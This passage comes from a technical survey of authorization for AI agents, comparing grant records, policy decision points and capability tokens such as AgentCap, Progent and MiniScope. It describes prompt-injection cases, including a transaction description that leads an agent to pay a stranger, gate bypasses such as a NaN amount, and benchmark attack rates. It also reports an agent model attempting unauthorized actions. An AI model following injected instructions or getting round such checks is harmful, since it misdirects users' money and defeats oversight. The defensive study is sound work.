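Withdrawing one permission can affect others that depend on it. Suppose the shop gives the manager the right to make refunds, and the manager passes it on to the support agent. If the manager leaves the company, the agent should lose the right too, unless it also has it from somebody else. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, published in September, show that a system can't work this out from a list of who has access now. Consider two histories:

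| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Shop to manager, manager to agent | Shop to manager, manager to agent, shop to agent |
| Access at 14:59 | Manager and agent | Manager and agent |
| Access after the shop revokes the manager's right at 15:00 | Nobody | Agent |

At 14:59 a list of current permissions is the same in both histories, and the same revocation follows. A system that kept only the list would have to treat the agent the same way in both, so it would be wrong in one of them, either by letting the agent continue without authority or by blocking an agent that the shop had authorized directly.

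The number of histories that produce the same access list grows quickly. Suppose the agent also passes its right to a worker, so the chain runs from the shop to the manager, the agent and then the worker. Three extra grants are possible: shop to agent, shop to worker, and manager to worker. None of them changes who has access now, so 2³ = 8 histories produce the same list. Each extra grant can matter later, when others are revoked. To find out whether the manager had authorized the worker directly, someone could revoke every other grant to the worker and check whether it still had access.

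For a chain of *N* people and agents below the shop, the number of possible extra grants is

*N*(*N* − 1) / 2

A system with a total of 20 people and agents has 190 possible grants and 2¹⁹⁰ histories that look the same today. Choi and colleagues prove that a system which never makes a mistake must be able to tell all these histories apart. Without revocation, one bit for each of the 20 would be enough to record who has access. When revocation is possible and the system keeps inactive grants in case they become valid again, it needs about 20² = 400 bits for each kind of right.

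Four hundred bits is only 50 bytes, which is easy to store, but the system has to record who gave each permission to whom. The Zanzibar relationship shown earlier doesn't include the giver, so the shop would need to record that separately. McGuinness's Mission record includes the approver, so the shop can find every Mission the departing manager approved.

A shop could keep less information by allowing each person or agent only one source for each right. Then History B couldn't occur, but an agent would have no backup when its only source disappeared. Summaries don't solve the problem either, because Choi and colleagues prove that a system that retains at most half the information about randomly chosen extra grants will be wrong about at least 11% of them on average, however much computation it does afterwards.

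They also tested whether language models could keep track of grants, using pairs of histories like A and B and counting a pair as correct only if the model got both right. Four models with publicly available weights got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right from an extract of up to 256 tokens, and 15 or 16 when a trusted system also supplied the current decision. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from the extract. The two extracts in each of those 32 pairs were identical, so the model could not tell the histories apart.

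A larger memory helped but was still unreliable. Qwen and Gemma, two of the open models, updated a memory of up to 1,024 tokens as new events arrived. Using that memory, they got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact record of the grants. The exact record always fitted within the limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the errors. Some memories had lost a grant that another grant depended on. In other cases, the memory passed every test but the model still gave the wrong answer.

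The practical conclusion is to keep the grants in a database outside the model and check each action against it. Choi and colleagues ran Qwen through 128 episodes in which the check was only advice and another 128 in which it could block an action. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set, so blocking did not improve its decisions. All eight went ahead when the check was advice, and none did when it could block them.

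### Completed actions and calls in progress

McGuinness notes that revoking a Mission doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent sent 600 customer records to an outside address before 15:05, the recipient still has them.

A call already under way is harder to handle. Suppose the PEP allows the refund at 14:59:59.9, the manager cancels at 15:00:00.0, and the payment processor receives the request at 15:00:00.2. The customer still gets $48 after the cancellation, even though every component worked correctly.

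Santos-Grueiro's tests handled one request at a time, so permission could not be revoked between the check and the action. A system that handles several at once must either check the permission again immediately before the action takes effect or ensure that the revocation and the action happen in a definite order. Otherwise, revocation blocks new calls but not those the system has already allowed.

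The last chance to check permission for a bank card refund is just before the shop sends the request, because the processor can't see the manager's cancellation. The shop could hold each approved refund for ten minutes and check the grant again before sending it. This gives the manager time to cancel, but every customer waits ten minutes longer. After the processor has paid, the manager can only ask the customer to return the money.

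## How narrowly can each method limit an action?

Cancelling a permission can't bring back money that the payment processor has already paid out, so the permission shouldn't cover the wrong refunds to begin with. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), from the identity company Auth0, describes a support agent that should issue only small goodwill refunds. The only billing scope available is `billing:write`, which also covers large refunds, subscription cancellations and changes to payment methods. If someone asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, the access system doesn't stop the agent from issuing it.

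A narrower permission can limit an action in seven ways:

| Limit | For the refund | What the check needs | Which method can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | `issue_refund` only | The tool's name, known in advance | All three |
| Resource | Order 1182 | The order number, known when the manager approves | All three |
| Arguments | At most $50 | The limit in advance, the amount at the call | All three, if the PEP reads the arguments |
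| Time | Before 18:00 | The deadline in advance, a clock at the call | All three |
| Number of uses | One | A shared count at the call | A grant record or token can state it, but a ledger has to count |
| Sequence | No emails to outsiders after reading customer records | What the agent has already done | A PDP that receives the session's history |
| Purpose | Only to settle case-311 | The assigned task, from a trusted source | All three can name the task, but none can check the model's reasons |

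A token's limits are fixed when the server issues it. If a colleague refunds $30 of order 1182 at 14:30, the agent's token from 14:05 still allows a $50 refund. A policy decision point (PDP) that reads the order at 15:00 can limit the refund to the remaining $20. A grant record can cover a whole task, so the manager could approve a total of $120 for a case involving three orders. The shop could then count every refund against that total, whichever token the agent used.

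A limit on an argument can combine a value stored in advance with one supplied during the call. In OpenFGA, an open-source engine that Auth0 created, the shop would store the $50 limit with the agent's permission for the order, and the software running the agent would supply the amount when the agent makes the call. If the call also contains a limit, the stored one takes precedence, so a misled agent can't raise the limit by adding a field to the call.

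Limiting a sequence of actions is harder because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, emailing a spreadsheet to a supplier is harmless unless the agent has just pasted customers' addresses into it.

### Exposing a tool without authorizing its use

Agent frameworks often limit only which tools an agent can call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose those tools, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it, so a correctly formatted account number would pass even if it belonged to an attacker.

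To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a mock payment system. The same call failed when it went through ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, because the account wasn't on the operator's list. ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes four checks:

1. The policy lists the tool.
2. Every restricted argument has a value on its list of allowed values.
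3. The amount, if there is one, is a real number between zero and the ceiling.
4. The call has an idempotency key, if the policy requires one.

The third check is worded that way because an early version refused amounts above the ceiling, which let NaN ("not a number") through, since it doesn't count as greater than anything. ScopeGate now requires proof that the amount is in range, and it denies the call if any check ends in an error.

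ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared bypass attempts and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that saw why its earlier calls were denied. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but ten is too few to show how often it would block legitimate work. The audit shows that choosing an agent's tools doesn't do most of what the table above lists. Applications built on these frameworks aren't necessarily insecure, since developers can add their own checks.

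The operator's list must stay fixed for the whole conversation, and nothing on it may come from a model. This works for a merchant's payout account, which rarely changes, but not for a personal assistant whose user wants to pay somebody new.

### How AgentCap decides who may be paid

AgentCap, the gate that Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, issues a separate token for each call. A wrapper around the tools sends each call the agent proposes to a policy engine, which signs a token if it approves. A gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool. AgentCap can accept a new recipient if the user named that person.

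A token for a $48 payment might contain these fields:

| Fields | Example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier and link to the audit record | `cap-5501`, `audit-9120` |
| Agent and session | `bank-assistant`, `session-12` |
| Action and resource | Write, `bank_account/transfers` |
| Declared intent | `send_payment` |
| Time of issue and expiry | 15:00:00, 15:00:30 |
| Number of calls | 1 |
| Agent's trust score at issue | 0.8 |
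| Permissions the agent must already hold | `get_balance` |
| Groups for prohibited combinations | `financial_write` |

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Ana $48 and gives her account number. While checking the balance and recent transactions, the agent reads a one-cent transfer from a stranger, whose description contains instructions to send $48 to another account. The misled model proposes both payments. The engine issues a token only if all seven conditions hold:

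| Condition | Payment to Ana | Payment to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isn't in a sandbox, cut off from its permissions | Yes | Yes |
| The policy's catalogue includes the capability | Yes | Yes |
| Protected arguments come from acceptable sources | Yes | **No** |
| The policy permits the declared intent | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | Yes | Yes |
| The agent holds the required permissions in this session | Yes | Yes |
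| The token wouldn't create a prohibited combination | Yes | Yes |

A valid permission to send a payment therefore doesn't determine who may receive it. The declared intent doesn't determine this either, because the model supplies it, and a misled model will declare `send_payment` whether the recipient is Ana or the stranger. Suresh and Gao accept this limit and use the intent only to tie the token to one purpose that the policy allows, so the agent can't reuse the token for another.

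The deciding condition is argument provenance, or where a value came from. The policy's author labels the user's instruction and selected application fields as trusted, and free text such as transaction descriptions as untrusted. AgentCap records the values that each source supplies and rejects a protected argument if only untrusted sources support it. Ana's account number passes because she typed it, even if it also appears in a transaction. The shop could protect the order number in the same way. The check would then accept 1182 because it came from the manager's instruction, and reject 1128 if it came only from a customer's email.

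Provenance checks cause trouble when the right value appears only in an untrusted source. If the user says "pay the attached invoice", the recipient's account number may appear only in the invoice. AgentCap will block the payment unless the policy marks that field as trusted, but then anyone who can send the user an invoice can choose the recipient. The user can avoid this by confirming the account number, but that adds another interruption.

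AgentCap's policy language also can't cap an argument. It can require the amount to come from a trusted source, but the shop would need another rule for a limit such as "at most $50". The token contains neither the recipient nor the amount, and the gateway compares only the action and resource with the call. The protection therefore depends on the wrapper forwarding the same arguments that the engine checked. Suresh and Gao assume that nobody has compromised the wrapper. A hash of the exact call, as in Coetzee's design, would let the gateway check that the arguments haven't changed.

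### Prohibited combinations and delegated tokens

AgentCap can refuse a permission because of other permissions the agent already holds. For example, a policy could prohibit an agent from holding permission both to read customer records and to email outsiders in the same session. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines such prohibitions with a ceiling on each role's permissions and a classifier that judges what the task needs.

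People can easily miss a dangerous pair among many permissions, so Suresh and Gao wrote a program that checks the policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the program found that six of the 28 possible pairs were prohibited and that no agent could hold both access to sensitive data and an outside communication channel. It also found that no agent could ever obtain `delete_customer`, because that capability's prerequisites conflicted with the prohibited combinations.

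These rules cover permissions that an agent holds at the same time, but AgentCap's tokens can expire within seconds. A shop should treat an expired token for reading records as still held, because the customer data stays in the model's context after the token expires.

If an agent delegates a token, the new token (marked with a prime) must satisfy five conditions:

action′ = action, resource′ = resource, budget′ ≤ budget, expiry′ ≤ expiry, depth′ < depth

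Depth is the number of further hand-overs allowed. The first two conditions prevent a worker from gaining a new kind of access, but they also prevent a supervisor from narrowing the resource. A supervisor with a token for all transfers can give a worker a token with fewer calls and less time, but not one limited to transfers to Ana. Niyikiza's tokens can be narrowed in this way.

### What the benchmarks measured

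Suresh and Gao ran the same tasks and attacks with and without AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | Loss on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
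| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop in attacks is so large that chance probably doesn't explain it. The smaller differences are less certain. AgentDojo has 97 tasks without attacks, so a loss of 3.1 points is only three tasks, and another run could easily give a different result.

Three kinds of attack still succeeded against GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change the agent's text reply, which a gate in front of tools can't prevent. Others used an argument the policy didn't protect, and others used a value from a field nobody had labelled. Suresh and Gao count the last two kinds as gaps in the policy, and a shop writing its own policy would probably leave some gaps too.

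The AgentCap policies were written specifically for these benchmarks, based on the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, and mapped each tool to the purposes it could serve. They were fixed before the test runs and included no rules that recognized particular attacks. But someone writing a policy for a real support agent can't see future requests, so the results show what AgentCap can do when its policy fits the tasks well.

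A low attack rate also doesn't prove that permissions are narrow, because it covers only the attacks somebody tried. *Ajar* (2026) tests this more directly. It presents a defence with calls that a task needs and calls that it doesn't, then measures two things:

- Sufficiency is the share of needed calls that the defence allows.
- Leakage is the share of unneeded calls that it allows, with more harmful calls counting for more.

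*Ajar* tested five defences on AgentDojo. Two of them had leakage within 0.009 of each other, but the agent's completion rates for ordinary tasks differed by 37 percentage points. An organization can therefore lose a lot of useful work without getting tighter permissions.

### Can software work out the narrowest permission?

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each task, because writing them all by hand takes too long. The model turns the user's request into rules about tools and their arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against those rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

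The agent may discover later that it needs more. In one example, a user asks it to carry out the tasks in an email, and only after opening the email does it find out that it must post a summary on Slack. The model can then propose a new policy, but it has just read text that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P′*. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the update is a narrowing when

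A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

A solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose the current policy allows refunds of up to $50 on order 1182:

| Proposed policy | Newly allowed call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $48 on order 1182 | None | Takes effect automatically |
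| Up to $80 on order 1182 | $65 on order 1182 | Needs approval |
| Up to $30 on orders 1182 and 1128 | $20 on order 1128 | Needs approval |

The last policy lowers the limit but still counts as an expansion because it adds an order. An injected email therefore can't widen the agent's permission unless someone approves the change. But narrowing needs no approval, so the email might still cause the model to narrow the policy so much that the proper refund fails.

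With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to simulate a careless user, so the results are evidence that the model wrote good policies, not that the approval step works. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so users would have few to review.

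*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that malicious tool results may loosen those policies. The solver detects the loosening, but it can't detect an initial policy that was too broad or a mistake by the approver.

Progent and AgentCap differ most in how they treat unexpected values. Suresh and Gao ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The agent completed 68.04% of tasks without attacks and 59.64% under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% under AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the values that the model anticipated from the request, whereas AgentCap accepts any value that trusted context supports for a protected argument. Shi and colleagues reported little loss of usefulness in their own tests of Progent. Suresh and Gao restored two attacks that the Progent release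 had disabled, but that can't explain a loss on tasks without attacks. Their comparison favors AgentCap because people wrote its policies for the benchmark, while Progent generated its own as it ran.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model write the permissions. They start from the OAuth scopes that services already publish, each of which covers a set of methods, the individual operations a service offers. The agent submits its plan, and a solver chooses the cheapest set of scopes that covers every planned call:

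minimize the sum of cost(*s*) over the chosen scopes *s*

Here cost(*s*) is based on the number of methods that scope *s* allows. The user then approves any scope that the agent doesn't already have.

This can expose unnecessary permissions. Zhu and colleagues found six overprivileged connectors in ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 methods when its tools needed only 32, and the extra methods included ones for changing and deleting emails. But MiniScope can't limit an action more narrowly than the published scopes do. If one scope covers all refunds, MiniScope can't prevent an attacker from changing 1182 to 1128, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from its guarantee.

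Sometimes a task has no single narrowest permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives the example of reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One sufficient scope allows 286 methods, including some that change data, while another allows 565 methods but is read-only. A solver that counts methods, as MiniScope does, would choose the first, although a company worried about damaged data would prefer the second. Xu found such conflicts in about 30% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its cloud services, and in 3.2% of tasks for Google's services. These tasks came from the companies' permission tables, so the rates may differ for real agents. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the permission.

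### The price of narrow limits

Least privilege requires an agent's permitted calls to match the calls its task needs. Extra calls leave room for misuse, while omitting needed calls blocks legitimate steps. Nobody knows every call an open-ended task will need when the agent starts it, so permitting fewer calls usually reduces the room for misuse but blocks more legitimate steps.

In AgentCap, one mistaken denial can lead to others. With the default settings, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, which is also the minimum for sending money in the example policy. Each denial multiplies the score by 0.7, so the first one lowers it to 0.56, and the agent can't send payments until its score is back to 0.8. That takes 79 normal outcomes, because each one closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. If the agent retries the payment twice instead, the score falls to 0.27 and AgentCap puts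 the agent in a sandbox. This is a sensible response to an attacker looking for gaps, but a harsh one if the user's only mistake was to leave the account number in an invoice.

The usual alternative to blocking an unforeseen step is to ask a person, which works only while the person reads the requests. People who see many requests tend to approve them without much thought, which is called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands they approve are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

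A test with dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. People blocked only 143 of 1,053, according to Hyrax, a software site reporting on Anthropic's research. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89%. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic mode, but one would expect fatigue to cause such a decline.

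*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that in 80 of them users had let the agent act without permission prompts. Other users were asked to approve commands whose effects they couldn't see. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, doesn't show what the script will do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that setting rules in advance protected users less than approving each action. In the study, 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The group with rules saw fewer prompts,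 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that approved each one.

This was mostly because participants put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. An "ask" rule narrows the agent's permission only when someone answers "no".

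The shop can avoid many of these questions by taking limits from instructions people already give. When the manager asks for a refund on order 1182, at most $50, before 18:00, the software can turn the request into limits on the resource, amount and time, and have the manager confirm them once. It then needs to ask again only if the agent proposes something outside those limits, such as a $65 refund. That prompt should show the order and the new amount, not a general request for "access to billing".

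## What must be built and run, alone or in combination?

Turning a manager's request into limits on an order, an amount and a time takes software that somebody has to build, run and repair. The methods need different parts:

| | Grant records | Policy decision point (PDP) | Capability tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | A durable store and an approval screen | A policy engine with access to current facts, such as the order database | An issuer, and a verifier in front of every tool |
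| What to guard | Write access to the store | Write access to the policies | Signing keys and each agent's private key |
| What the policy enforcement point (PEP) needs | The latest status of each grant | A connection to the PDP, or its own copy of the policies | The issuer's public keys and any revocation list |
| What people maintain | Schemas for actions, and the canonicalizer's list of equivalent calls | Rules, and the mapping from each tool call to a request | Limits that issuer and verifier interpret alike, and a schedule for replacing keys |

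Maintenance probably takes the most work over the years, because tools change. If a developer adds a `currency` argument to `issue_refund`, a limit of 50 no longer means $50. Someone then has to update the canonicalizer, the PDP's mapping and rules, and the limits in new tokens. COAZ keeps the mapping in the tool's own schema (OpenID Foundation, 2026), so a developer who changes the tool can see it. Someone still has to write the rules, though. Uchibeke notes that people must write and update the 21 published policy packs of the Open Agent Passport (OAP) by hand.

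A token issuer also needs information about how orders and refunds work. *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls* (McGuinness) gives three ways to supply it. The shop can build the issuer for its own refund system, adopt a vocabulary that many services share, or have the issuer query the refund system's PDP before issuing a token. The last option requires the shop to run a PDP as well as an issuer.

All three methods also need a PEP that the agent can't bypass. Hiding a tool from the agent's catalogue doesn't prevent a bypass, because a client can call a tool by name without listing it first. The shop has to take the payment key away from the agent and give it to the PEP, then find every other program that holds a copy, such as an old nightly script. In *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, a draft report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) apply the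 same reasoning to the keys that prove who holds a token. They want a component more predictable than the agent to hold those keys and sign on the agent's behalf.

### What the published timings include

Four papers report how long their checks take, and the results range from less than a tenth of a millisecond to 174 milliseconds:

| System | Work timed | Typical time | 95th percentile | Setting |
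|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | Issue a token | 0.067 ms (median) | Not given | 10,000 repetitions |
| AgentCap | Verify a token | 0.080 ms (median) | Not given | 10,000 repetitions |
| CapLease | Issue, prepare and commit one use | 0.92 ms (mean) | 1.41 ms | A transactional SQL ledger |
| Faramesh | Canonicalize, evaluate and record | 2.24 ms (median) | 9.61 ms | One process on an Apple M1, with a local log |
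| OAP, cloud | Look up the passport, evaluate and sign | 53 ms (median) | 63 ms | Time on the server only |
| OAP, local | Evaluate on the same machine | 174 ms (median) | 243 ms | A separate Python process |

None of the papers' timings include a network trip from the PEP to a separate server. Suresh and Gao timed individual steps and don't mention a network. Xu and colleagues used SQLite, a database that runs inside the application. Uchibeke's 53 milliseconds cover the server's work, including about 8 for handling the web request, but exclude the travel time of the request and reply.

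The timings also cover different work. AgentCap's issuing time covers a policy check and a signature, while CapLease's covers three changes to a stored record. Fatmi timed canonicalization (median 0.42 milliseconds), evaluation against 256 policies (0.94 milliseconds) and writing a decision record (0.71 milliseconds).

We can't conclude from these figures that tokens are faster than PDPs, because much of the difference comes from how and where each system ran. Uchibeke attributes about 10 milliseconds of each cloud decision to making an Ed25519 signature. AgentCap's whole issuing step, which also includes making an Ed25519 signature, takes 0.067 milliseconds, about 150 times less. OAP is also slower on a local machine than in the cloud, which Uchibeke attributes to Python process overhead.

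CapLease handled 4,650 operations a second with eight workers. If an operation is one full cycle of 0.92 milliseconds, eight independent workers could complete 8,696 a second. The measured rate is a little over half of that, presumably because the workers had to wait for one another to update the ledger. Faramesh handled 7,800 actions a minute with one worker, or one every 7.7 milliseconds. That is more than three times the median decision time, so either some decisions were very slow or the throughput test included other work.

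In a real system, network delay may matter more than the time the check takes. If the PEP and AgentCap's policy engine ran on different machines with a 2-millisecond round trip between them, issuing and verifying a token would take about 2.15 milliseconds, 93% of it network delay.

Uchibeke says that tool calls typically take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds, so even OAP's 53 milliseconds would hardly delay a refund. An agent that makes 300 calls for one task would spend about 16 seconds waiting for decisions, which its user might notice. These waits don't include writing the audit log, which OAP does after returning the decision. A shop that wants the log entry stored before it pays a refund would wait about 9 milliseconds longer.

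### When a part fails

The methods depend on different parts, so one may keep working when another stops:

| Failure | PEP looks up a grant | PEP asks a PDP | PEP checks a token offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant store down | Stops | Works if its facts are stored elsewhere | Works until the token expires |
| PDP unreachable | Works | Stops | Works |
| Token-signing key stolen | Finds no grant for a forged permission | Applies its rules, possibly to a forged identity | Accepts forged tokens |
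| Clock wrong | Misjudges deadlines | Misjudges deadlines | Misjudges deadlines and may reject every proof |
| Policy mistaken | Keeps the limits that the manager approved | Gives wrong answers until someone corrects the rule | Keeps the limits from when the token was issued |

Suppose the grant store is down for 40 minutes and the shop usually makes three refunds a minute. If refunds fail closed, 120 customers have to wait. Tokens the agent already holds would still pass an offline check, but the count of their uses is probably in the same store, so the PEP should block refunds anyway. It can still let the agent read orders.

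Restoring a backup can do more harm than the outage. If the shop restores one from 14:00, it loses the manager's approval from 14:02 and the record that the agent used it at 15:00. The agent may then ask again with the same confirmation. The ledger will create a new record, whose new identifier produces a new idempotency key, so the payment processor would treat the request as a new refund. Xu and colleagues exclude this case from CapLease's guarantee by assuming that nobody rolls the ledger back. After restoring a backup, the shop should compare the ledger with the processor's list of refunds before it allows any more.

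When the PDP is unreachable, failing closed stops every call that needs a decision, including harmless ones. Fatmi tested Faramesh with 200 timeouts and emergency stops, and it denied or deferred the action every time. The shop can avoid depending on a separate PDP by running the policy engine inside the PEP. Zagidulin and Caballero describe Cedarling, which runs Cedar in a browser, on a phone or in a gateway and needs no network to evaluate a request once it has loaded its policies. But each copy of the policies may be out of date, and anyone who can read a copy can learn who may do what. The engine still needs the order database to check whether the bank has reversed a payment.

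Operators can configure Uchibeke's OAP to allow calls when the authorization service is down, for development or migration, and the audit log records the override. This would be a mistake for refunds, because an attacker could bypass the policy by taking the service offline.

A stolen signing key causes no outage, so the shop may not notice the theft. The thief can write a token for a $500 refund on any order, and every PEP that relies on the signature alone will accept it. Failing closed means rejecting everything signed with that key, which also stops legitimate agents until they get new tokens. Every PEP then needs the new keys. Under Hardt's AAuth draft, as Zagidulin and Caballero describe it, services should keep using stored keys for up to 24 hours after a failed download. This keeps agents working through an ordinary outage, but a thief who can block the download may be able to use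 a stolen key for a day. A PEP that also looks up the grant record would refuse the forged refund, as long as the thief can't write to the store.

Clock errors affect every method that has deadlines. If the PEP's clock is ten minutes slow, the refund permission works until 18:10. If the clock is five minutes fast, a five-minute token has already expired when it arrives. Niyikiza's signed proofs are more sensitive. Their recommended tolerance is 30 seconds, so a PEP whose clock is 40 seconds off would reject all of them. Cancellations and use counts still work because neither depends on the time of day. The shop should have its servers compare their clocks regularly and raise an alarm well before the error reaches 30 seconds.

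Failing closed does not protect against a mistaken policy, because no component has failed. An overly strict rule produces complaints, but one that is too loose may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

A PDP applies such a mistake to every order at once, but a correction also takes effect on the next call. A token issued under a bad rule keeps its limit until it expires. Cedar has an advantage here because its language has no loops or recursion, and software can check whether a new set of policies expands permissions, much as Progent's solver does. That check wouldn't catch a change in the data, though. If someone accidentally enters 500 as the refund limit for an order, the permission grows without any change to the policy.

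### Who decides when the refund service belongs to another company?

Suppose a separate seller supplied the kettle through the shop's website and runs its own refund service. The shop's manager has approved the refund, but the seller has to pay it, and the two companies don't share a PDP or a store of authorization records.

The seller's PEP could query the shop's PDP through the Authorization API, but Zagidulin and Caballero argue against relying on another organization's PDP. The seller would have to trust that server, the shop's token issuers and the shop's claims about identity. In their view, this merges the two companies into a single trust domain. The PDP also returns only a decision, with no evidence that the seller could verify independently. If the shop later denied approving the refund, the seller would have only its own log as evidence.

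Their other objection is that a PDP bases its answer on what the named person or agent may generally do, and treats the order in the request as a separate input. They call this ambient authority and consider it open to confused-deputy attacks. They prefer certificate capabilities, which are chains of signed permissions such as those in the formats zCaps and UCANs. Their comparison shows which services must be reachable at each step:

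| Step | OAuth | zCaps and UCANs | Cedar inside the PEP | PDP behind the Authorization API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the first permission | Authorization server | None | Policy store | Not part of the standard |
| Pass on a narrower permission | Authorization server | None | Policy store | Not part of the standard |
| Check a permission | None for signed tokens, with stored keys | None, with the chain and keys stored | None, with stored policies | PDP |
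| Learn of a revocation | Authorization server, or wait for expiry | The called service's revocation records | Policy store | PDP |

The shop could sign a certificate permitting one refund of up to $50 on order 1182. The seller could verify it without contacting the shop and keep it as evidence. But every method needs somewhere to record a revocation, and Zagidulin and Caballero found none that defines what should happen when the network splits and a revocation can't be delivered.

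The best argument for PDPs here is that the seller can run its own. The seller checks the shop's signature and then queries its own PDP about facts only the seller has, such as whether the kettle has come back. Zagidulin and Caballero recommend using a PDP this way, and also to decide which capabilities to hand out, but they object to making a PDP the sole basis for access.

The objection about ambient authority is also weaker against a policy like the shop's, which allows a refund only if the task in the token matches the task on the order. But every rule that permits refunds must include this check, because a single broad permission for managers would bypass it.

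Certificates also leave some problems for the companies to settle. The seller must know which of the shop's keys to trust, and both companies must agree on what `refund.issue` means. UCANs have a syntax for conditions but no shared vocabulary for them. UCANs and zCaps identify people and agents by opaque identifiers, so the seller needs another source to find out whom to bill. Zagidulin and Caballero's criteria largely follow a list by Stiegler, a researcher on capability systems, and this may have favored such systems in the comparison. Their report is a working group's consensus draft from 17 November and still needs approval from the foundation's steering committee.

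Counting refunds is harder without a shared store. If both the shop and the seller can refund order 1182, each might pay $48 because neither sees the other's ledger. They can divide the $50 limit in advance, for example into $20 for the shop and $30 for the seller, or let only one of them issue refunds.

### Carrying permission or deciding at the call

McGuinness compares tokens and PDPs using the example of an agent that prepares a packet of documents for a company's board. The agent reads the third-quarter finances from one MCP server, creates a document on another and notifies the audit committee through a third. Each MCP server has its own authorization server. The user approves the whole task in one sentence, but that approval doesn't automatically authorize any of the three calls.

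| | Narrow token | PDP at the resource |
|---|---|---|
| When the decision happens | Before the call, at the authorization server | During the call |
| Delay | A token request, then a local check | An evaluation for each consequential call |
| Best suited to | Permission that passes through several services, or services that can't reach a PDP | Decisions that depend on the resource's own data or on recent changes |
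| Main difficulty | The issuer must understand the resource, and tokens multiply | Other parties can't verify the decision, and approvals and logs end up in separate places |

If the user loses access to the finance system before the call, a server that checks tokens offline may still hand over confidential data. But a token can be passed along a chain of services, whereas a PDP's answer is useful to the next service only if that service trusts it.

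The delays depend on how often the agent reuses a token. If getting a token takes *a* milliseconds, checking it takes *v*, and asking a PDP takes *p*, then *n* calls are quicker with a token when

*a* + *nv* < *np*, which means *n* > *a* / (*p* − *v*)

With *a* = 60, *v* = 0.1 and *p* = 10, the token saves time from the seventh call. A token for a single refund is never used that many times. Narrow tokens therefore lose much of their speed advantage, unless the agent can narrow tokens offline.

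McGuinness also describes a hybrid, an individual proposal called Transaction Challenge. The finance server would refuse the call and return a precise description of the transaction. The agent would take that description to the authorization server, get a token for that transaction alone, and try again. The agent would not have to work out which permission to request, but it would need an extra round trip.

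Neither tokens nor PDPs keep track of the whole task. The user may have to approve the finance query, the document and the notification separately, and an auditor has to match three sets of logs by time and user. *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls Need a Mission* (2026), also by McGuinness, adds one grant record, the Mission, that all three servers can refer to. Its permissions for the board packet have an entry for each server:

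| Server | Action | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | `query_financials` | Third quarter of 2026, Example Corp |
| Documents | `create_doc` | Board-packet template, confidential |
| Workflow | `notify_reviewer` | Audit committee |

Each server keeps its own policy and can still deny a call. The document server might accept a token, while the finance server might use a PDP because access to its data can change at any time. Both the token and the PDP's decision refer to the same Mission, so each call can use either method and still appear in the same audit trail.

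McGuinness traces what happens when the agent needs something that nobody approved:

1. Two hours into the task, the agent asks a fourth server for data on important customers.
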